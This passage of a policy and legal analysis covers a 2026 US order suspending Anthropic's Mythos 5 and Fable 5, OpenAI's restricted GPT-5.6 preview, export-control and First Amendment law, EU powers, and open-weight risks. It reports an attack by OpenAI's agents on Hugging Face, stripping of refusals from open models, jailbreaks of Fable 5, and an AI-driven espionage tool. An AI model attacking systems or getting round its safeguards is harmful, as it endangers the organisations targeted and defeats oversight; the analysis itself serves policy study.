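Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks that followed as intense and daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access. Anthropic described them as American organisations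 that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense for enforcement, because its customers were a small number of organisations that officials could put on a list. Fable 5, which served the general public, stayed offline. The second letter also replaced the nationality test, which Anthropic could not apply, with a list it could check customers against. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

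On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report any malicious activity it found.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described part of this as a continuation of earlier work, so the government may have gained somewhat less from the order than the list suggests.

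Anthropic had also trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic ended the dispute, which had begun with a ban on a class of people, partly by tightening a block on one function. It didn't need to know anyone's nationality to do this.

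Fable 5 returned on 1 July, more than 18 days after going offline. Anthropic first restored it on its own website, API and applications, and the large cloud services soon followed. Vercel restored the model the same day, and Zheng told its customers that the model was the same but had different classifiers, and advised them to name a substitute model in case it refused a request.

Anthropic could restore the service quickly because it had kept the weights. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, even though the licence requirement was gone. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

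### What the interruption cost

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, made the clearest claim of damage. It was an American customer, but some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's complaint that the order disrupted its product, sidelined its engineers and made it lose ground it could not regain.

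No court tested Legion's claims. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. "Existential" seems a strong word for an interruption of less than three weeks. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the shutdown, so customers had had little time to come to depend on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8. But Legion didn't know the interruption would be so short, and a company has to plan for the possibility that "until further notice" means months.

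Banning a model that customers had used for two years would probably have done much more damage. By then a business may have tested its products with that model, trained staff to use it and promised its own customers a certain quality. Developers normally give notice before they retire a model, but the June order gave users none.

Stopping a service may also harm security. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find holes in their own systems lost it for at least two weeks, while any attacker who already had another way of finding those holes could keep using it.

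### How allied governments reacted

The order treated America's allies the same as its adversaries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days. Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. President Emmanuel Macron of France was more critical, calling the limits a "bad thing" and the reaction in some respects "strictly nationalist" at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said a solution should not discriminate against partners.

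Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be cut off overnight. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla made much the same argument. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, wrote that the American approach closely resembled China's because the state asserts control over the technology in both countries.

The order's effect on policy is unclear. The European Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the letter, and was already planning to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years. The order gave supporters of such plans a good example to cite. But Europe has few companies that could replace Anthropic, and Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that racing to match the largest American models was worth the expense. She suggested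 smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but released few details. It would amount to a list of approved customers, drawn up partly by country. Hospitals and companies in allied countries might then keep their access during a future ban, but the host would need to know who its users were before the order arrived.

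### Approving customers for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a limited preview for about 20 companies.

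OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, telling employees that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). One route to the model was Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models. A reseller can apply an approval list much more easily than a nationality rule, since it only has to check an account against about 20 names.

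GPT-5.6 had not yet been released, so the limits delayed access to it without taking anything from existing users. A delay is harder to see than a shutdown, but OpenAI still objected. It said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release.

Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would make GPT-5.6 available to the public two days later. The restricted period lasted 13 days, five days shorter than the interruption to Fable 5.

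Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied this, saying that permission was neither required nor granted and that companies decided when to release their models. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June in which President Trump ruled out compulsory licensing before release. However, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick had written on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

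Formally, OpenAI could have refused the request, and the limited preview was not a service ban. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor's newest models off the market in a single evening. A company in that position has good reason to cooperate, especially if it can keep the restriction short and have a say in who gets access first.

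## What legal powers exist for each ban, and would they hold up in court?

No court decided whether the June order was lawful, because the government withdrew it first. The United States has no statute written for blocking AI models, so officials have to fit either ban into an older law, and they chose export control. The European Union has a statute that expressly allows restricting or recalling a model, although it is easier to apply to a hosted model than to a file that people have downloaded.

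### Export law and published files

The Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology" (roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item). They do not cover software or technology that someone has made available to the public without limits on passing it on, for example by posting it on a public website.

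Export regulations stop applying to model weights as soon as a developer publishes them. ECCN 4E091, the Biden administration's short-lived category for weights, kept this exemption, so it could not have worked as a publication ban.

The Commerce Department wrote the exemption and could amend it. The exemption already excludes some encryption software, as well as files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts. Excluding the weights of powerful models too would turn export control into a publication ban, but a poorly targeted one, because export law is about foreigners and a public download page serves everyone. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check each recipient's identity, which would destroy open access, while the control would do little about misuse within the United States. For example, an American who downloads the weights at home and uses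 them to write malware has not exported anything.

The exemption also reflects First Amendment values of free access to information, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce would therefore have to defend any exception for weights against a free-speech challenge. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

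### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and "deemed exports". A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

Both rules apply fairly easily to the weights themselves. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights probably receives the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem. But almost none of the people who lost Fable 5 ever had access to its weights.

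Lawyers have defended the order in three ways. The first is based on the purpose of export law. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. On this view, if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, officials can reasonably stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

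Another defence relies on distillation, through which access to a model may eventually transfer some of its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to make this argument but finds it weak. In 2016 Commerce explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules on deemed exports, which cover transfers to foreigners in the United States, also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. They exclude it even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model count as a release.

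The third defence treats the model's answers as the export. Export law defines technology as information necessary for certain activities, and an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might qualify. According to another article in Just Security, frontier models can likely generate information controlled under both the military and the dual-use export rules. This seems the best of the three arguments, because the user does receive the answer. But it covers only dangerous answers, and the letter required a licence for the models as a whole. A Spanish lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a lease receives no controlled technology. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to justify the blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether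 the safeguards were that unreliable.

The opposing case is that export controls have traditionally not applied to foreigners who use American software online, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. An analysis in Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) similarly argues that the rules assume one party transfers an identifiable item to another, whereas a hosted model responds to anyone who sends it a request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of controls to model access unprecedented.

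The legal provisions cited in the letter also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign person, including those in Canada and France. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, which is broader but still requires an export.

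Anthropic might also have used the exemption for published material. Commerce could have argued that Anthropic had never published the weights. But Commerce would have had trouble relying on that argument if it also claimed that the export was access to the model, or the model's answers, because Anthropic had been offering those to the general public.

The critics have the better case on the text of the regulations, but Anthropic might not have won quickly. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. A company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It would face criminal and civil penalties if it kept serving foreigners in the meantime, so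 even an order with a weak legal basis can work until the case is decided.

### Other powers the president might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions, covers a wider range of dealings than export law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already forbid some cloud services. The president could try to use the same power to stop a company from serving a model to particular countries or people.

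However, the Berman Amendment to IEEPA protects speech by barring the president from using the act to control "informational materials". Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its outputs fall into that category, and published weights might too. The act is therefore a doubtful basis for a publication ban, and only a somewhat better one for a service ban against named adversaries.

The Defense Production Act looks even less suitable. It lets the president direct scarce materials and services towards national defence. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress meant it to secure supplies, and that this power does not extend to keeping them from the public. Weights are also hard to call scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

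### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts apply it to the whole government. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and he sued after the department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it.

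Bernstein won in a federal district court in 1996 and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Snuffle's code was therefore protected as speech, even though a computer could also run it. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, and the case ended before the larger panel ruled. Courts therefore don't have to follow *Bernstein*, although it is well known and persuasive.

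In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about exporting encryption software, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. This protection does not necessarily prevent a court from blocking the code's distribution. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

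### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment doesn't generally protect distributing weights. His reasons are that nobody writes weights, even experts can't read them, and people use them to run a model rather than to tell each other how a program works, as they do with source code. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Giving someone a padlock may be the best way to show them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would protect almost any object or action.

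Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights that training produces. They compare weights to object code and say that the appeals court in *Bernstein* refused to protect object code. But according to Rozenshtein, the court expressly left object code undecided, and the lower court had been willing to protect it. The comparison may still be right, but it has less legal authority than their paper suggests.

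*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. It argues that weights are data, that lawyers are wrong to treat them as code, and that the data in a language model represent an enormous collection of speech. Developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. The Supreme Court had just held, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms.

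Paradis also rejects the argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect model weights because people can't read them. Nobody can read the etchings on a CD or the raw numbers in a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects both. He gives the example of two language models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC transcripts. Their answers would differ starkly, and each model would reflect something of its creator's point of view.

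The analogy with a photograph is limited because decoding a photograph returns the picture its author took, while running a model can produce text that nobody involved has thought of. Most users also want weights to get work done rather than to learn what Moonshot thinks. But Paradis is surely right about some laws. If Congress banned models trained on left-wing newspapers, a court would not uphold the ban on the ground that weights are only numbers.

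Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating weights and outputs as tools that people can use for expression, with some protection but less than speech itself. On this view, whether a law survives would depend on its purpose. A law against models that criticise the government would fail, while a law against models that can take down a power grid would have a good chance of being upheld. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. That is sensible advice for Congress, because adding the protections would be less of a burden than losing in court.

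A service ban raises a different free-speech problem, because it takes the model away from people who use it to write, read and learn. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a model, as an amplified form of that person's own speech. Salib, a law professor, disagrees. He says a model's answer isn't the asker's speech, just as another person's answer wouldn't be. But he accepts that the First Amendment offers some protection when the government regulates listening, or tools for speaking such as loudspeakers.

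Rozenshtein's 2024 article concedes that, although a ban on distributing weights might violate a right to use AI models if one exists, most users can get what they need from a hosted model. This makes a publication ban easier to defend while the API stays open. That defence would no longer apply if the government closed the API as well.

### Prior restraint and licences

A prior restraint is an order that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

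The government has met that test at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. An order against publishing model weights could easily fail in the same way.

If weights are speech, an order to Moonshot or Meta not to publish a particular model would closely resemble these cases, and the government would need strong evidence about that model. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI destruction. A court would have more to consider now, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. But that attack involved closed models, and a judge would still want to know what releasing the model in question would cause.

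A licensing scheme is easier to defend. It forbids nothing outright and only requires developers to get approval first, which Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow such schemes for films, parades and similar activities if they have certain safeguards:

- The law must set clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.
- Officials must decide promptly.
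- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must justify a refusal. The applicant doesn't have to prove that publication is safe.

The June order had almost none of these. It had no end date and no published conditions. These gaps would matter a great deal if a court decided that using Fable 5 involves protected speech. A licensing law for weights could fill them, for example by giving the testers 30 days and letting the developer publish if they found nothing.

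The last safeguard fits badly with how safety testing usually works. Mark and Scher want developers to make a safety case, a documented argument that their model is safe enough to release. Courts would want the government to show that the model is dangerous. A law could require developers to submit evidence and still leave the final burden with the government, but the government would then have to allow the release of a model that nobody knows much about.

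### How Mark and Scher's conclusion fares

Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme even if the First Amendment protects AI models. Much depends on which level of scrutiny judges apply. A law that regulates speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and needs only a substantial connection to an important government interest. Mark and Scher list several cases since *Bernstein* in which courts applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the government, including one about exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors.

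It is hard to choose a threshold that is both content-neutral and narrowly tailored. A rule based on training compute or parameter count looks content-neutral because it doesn't depend on what a model can say. But it also covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones, so it would do badly under strict scrutiny. Paradis thinks courts should apply that standard, and he specifically mentions laws about the size of language models. A rule based on tested abilities, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, is much more narrowly tailored, but it looks content-based because officials would be judging the model by the text it produces.

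Mark and Scher think a law could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. The case supports their argument, but the law in *Holder* covered help to named groups, and a developer who publishes weights is not choosing to help anyone in particular.

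Paradis acknowledges that laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases. The two sides are therefore closer in practice than their arguments about the nature of weights suggest. Both would probably expect a court to uphold a narrow law about a demonstrated ability to build weapons, and Paradis would expect it to strike down a broad one. Mark and Scher's conclusion holds up reasonably well for the narrow law, but it should be treated as preliminary, since Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the work as "a starting point" for further research.

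The argument about Congress seems stronger. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan that would have restructured electricity generation. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Commerce would have trouble convincing a court that a 2018 export statute implicitly gave it control over which AI models Americans may publish.

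Even with a new statute, the agency might act too slowly. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. That is seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Congress could waive most of these steps, and there are exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs. Without a waiver or an exception, a developer could release several generations of models before the first threshold took effect.

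### Executive Order 14409 and Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary review in which the government can examine developers' powerful new models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer that refuses the review and releases its model anyway breaks no law.

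The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because Commerce can threaten immediate export controls against a company that doesn't cooperate. That threat has some force against an American company with a closed model, as the June letter showed. It has much less force against a developer planning to publish weights, because export law exempts weights once they are public. The federal review is therefore weakest for open-weight releases, which the government can't later undo.

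A voluntary scheme is even weaker for Chinese models, because Moonshot and Z.ai have little reason to show the US government their unreleased weights and the scheme doesn't compel them to. American officials instead examine these models after release. The National Law Review reports that the government's evaluators judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. They could measure what the model did, but it was too late to approve or refuse its release. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks as developers of closed models would.

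A ban on Chinese weights would also affect Americans' rights. The Supreme Court has protected the right of people in the United States to receive foreign propaganda, because the First Amendment covers listeners as well as speakers. An American researcher who wants to study Kimi K3 therefore has free-speech rights even if Moonshot, its developer in Beijing, has none.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is one of two bills that would fill some of the gaps. Rozenshtein describes it as extending export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes its target more narrowly, as remote access to advanced AI chips. On that reading, it might not cover a chatbot unless Commerce first put the model on a control list. The bill had not become law when Commerce sent its June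 letter. Critics of the letter can fairly ask why the House passed the bill if Commerce already had the power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The other bill, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, would let Commerce control exports of certain AI systems. This would give a service ban or a control on unpublished weights a clearer legal basis, but it would not by itself settle whether the government can stop an American from publishing weights to other Americans. Neither bill creates a licence with the safeguards that Mark and Scher describe.

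### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, separately from the products built with them. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

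These powers apply to both kinds of release, because under the act a company can put a model on the European market through an API or a download. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and discuss possible remedies with the provider. This takes longer than an American letter, but the provider knows which law applies and can challenge the decision in the EU courts. A court would consider whether the measure was necessary and proportionate, including its effect on freedom of expression. EU law has no direct equivalent of the strong American presumption against prior restraints.

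Open-source developers are exempt from preparing the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

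The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Kimi K3 would have passed the EU threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Developers of many leading open-weight models will therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers of smaller open models are exempt from some paperwork, but the Commission's enforcement powers still cover those models.

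The act does not require a licence before a model's first release, and the Commission has no general power to make a developer wait for approval. Officials may hear about a model while it is still in training, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission has a better opportunity to intervene if the developer first offers the model to Europeans through an API. The model is then already on the market, and the Commission could try to restrict it before the developer publishes the weights.

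Recall is the least certain of the three remedies. The act defines recall of an AI system as getting it back from the businesses using it, taking it out of service or disabling it, but gives no separate definition for models. A provider can easily recall a hosted model by switching it off for European customers. Once a model has been downloaded, the provider can delete its own copy from repositories, ask others to do the same and warn known users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the provider can't disable the copies other people hold.

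A court might therefore interpret an order to recall published weights as requiring only reasonable efforts. It would be unlikely to fine Moonshot for failing to retrieve every copy, but it might fine the company for leaving the download page up. The Commission would achieve more by restricting the model early than by recalling it later.

### Which ban has the firmer legal basis?

| | Publication ban | Service ban |
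|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No clear power now; a new licensing law might survive if it were narrow | Export law worked once in practice, but its use was legally doubtful |
| **European Union** | No approval needed before first release; the Commission can act once a model is on the market | The same express power, and the provider is able to comply fully |

In the United States, a service ban currently has the better legal basis, because the Commerce Department at least has a statute it can plausibly cite. A new act of Congress could give a publication ban the better basis. Congress can fix a gap in export law, but it can't override the First Amendment, and a service ban would take a tool for reading and writing away from millions of people. A narrow licensing law for weights would let them keep using hosted models, and in Mark and Scher's view, weights aren't speech.

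The EU has given the Commission the same power over publication and services, so the difference between the two bans there is mostly practical. China's draft would expressly control transfers of weights and exempt online services, making the power to ban publication the firmer one. Under current American law, the power to ban a service is firmer.

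## What does publication make possible that a hosted service does not?

A court asked to uphold a publication ban would want to know what harm the publication would cause. Much depends on the model, but a developer who publishes weights always gives up some control over it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the main losses: users can switch off filters, alter the model and pass on copies, and nobody can monitor what they do with it or take it back.

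| | Model used through a host | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| **Can users remove the safeguards?** | No, though they can sometimes get past them | Yes |
| **Can anyone else see how they use it?** | The host can | Usually not |
| **Can anyone close their account?** | The host can, but they may open another | There is no account |
| **Can the developer correct a fault for everyone?** | Yes, by changing the version on the servers | Only for users who install the new version |
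| **Can the developer undo the release?** | Yes | No |

The middle column describes what a host can do. Some hosts do very little of it, and a publication ban would prevent less harm if people moved to one of those hosts.

### Removing the safeguards

A hosted model usually has two kinds of safeguard. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are part of the weights. The host also runs separate programs for filtering and monitoring. A person who downloads the weights can run them without the filters, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. Removing the refusals takes some work because it means changing the weights.

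Removing the refusals from a published model no longer takes much work. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered models. Journalists used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to requests involving a chemical attack, credit card theft and child sexual abuse.

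The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own before launch.

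The tests show that the altered models answer instead of refusing, which is good evidence about how long refusals last after publication. They are weak evidence about how much harm follows, because they don't show that the answers were correct or that a criminal would learn more from them than from a library. The lethal dose of a poison, for example, is in reference books.

The evidence of actual harm is better for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A host could have blocked such requests and reported the users. But image generators are usually far smaller than leading language models, so a publication ban with a threshold like the one in China's draft would not have covered them.

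Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance might therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Hosted models also have weaknesses. Amazon's researchers got past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies used the fine-tuning services that some hosts offer. A publication ban would leave those services running, but the host can inspect the training data and withdraw the altered model afterwards.

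Technically skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced closed models, according to The Irish Times, but people with little technical knowledge can download open models from which others have already removed the refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker with a model's weights can remove its refusals, which exposes what the model can already do, and can also train it to do more. To assess the risk of publishing a model, a developer therefore has to test a version trained to be more dangerous than the one it plans to publish.

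To estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned copies to try to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating a threat and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. It then compared the fine-tuned models with other open and closed models.

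The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. It may have slightly increased biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

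The open model sometimes scored close to the closed one. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models on that test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Zhang concludes from the study that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, a stronger claim than Wallace and colleagues' "may marginally increase".

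The design is good because few attackers have OpenAI's staff or training technology. If OpenAI couldn't make the model dangerous, a criminal group working at the time probably couldn't either. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the worst case can get worse after the test, because the published weights stay available while methods for improving a model keep getting better.

The result does not necessarily apply to other models. Kimi K3 is much more capable than gpt-oss, so a government that wanted to know whether Kimi K3's weights were safe to publish would need a new study with equally determined testers.

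### Seeing misuse and closing accounts

A host can monitor requests and close accounts, but the developer of a downloaded model normally never sees the requests. Tse and colleagues write that the developer can't detect abuse or trace an incident back to a particular user. The developer also can't ensure that output is labelled as AI-generated, because users can remove the labelling.

In the largest recent case, it is hard to tell what a publication ban would have changed. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks by a China-linked group that the security company calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan an intrusion and choose commands while a human operator picks the targets. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that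 a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, but it also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

The firm figure for organisations compromised is nine, the number in which CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the total at 140. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains the difference: CrowdStrike said that roughly 70% of the targets were either confirmed as compromised or showed evidence of a successful intrusion with moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that ARTEX could exceed 1,500 commands an hour, while a human attacker typically entered up to 40.

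DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells access through an API, and neither Help Net Security nor The Vanguard USA reports which the group used. CrowdStrike's description of "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" is at most weak evidence of a paid service. If the group used the API, a publication ban would have made no difference, and DeepSeek could have closed the account. The planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion, so a host would have had plenty of activity to inspect. If the group ran downloaded weights, nobody outside the group could have seen or stopped the requests.

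iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without DeepSeek's weights, Vapor Panda might have switched to one of those models and tried to get past its safeguards.

NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, that groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. The timing suggests that AI helped, but doesn't prove it. In explaining why Chinese hackers like DeepSeek, TeamT5's chief analyst said that it was relatively powerful and had very weak safeguards against cyber misuse. He said that Western models were highly sought after, but that their safeguards took much more effort to bypass.

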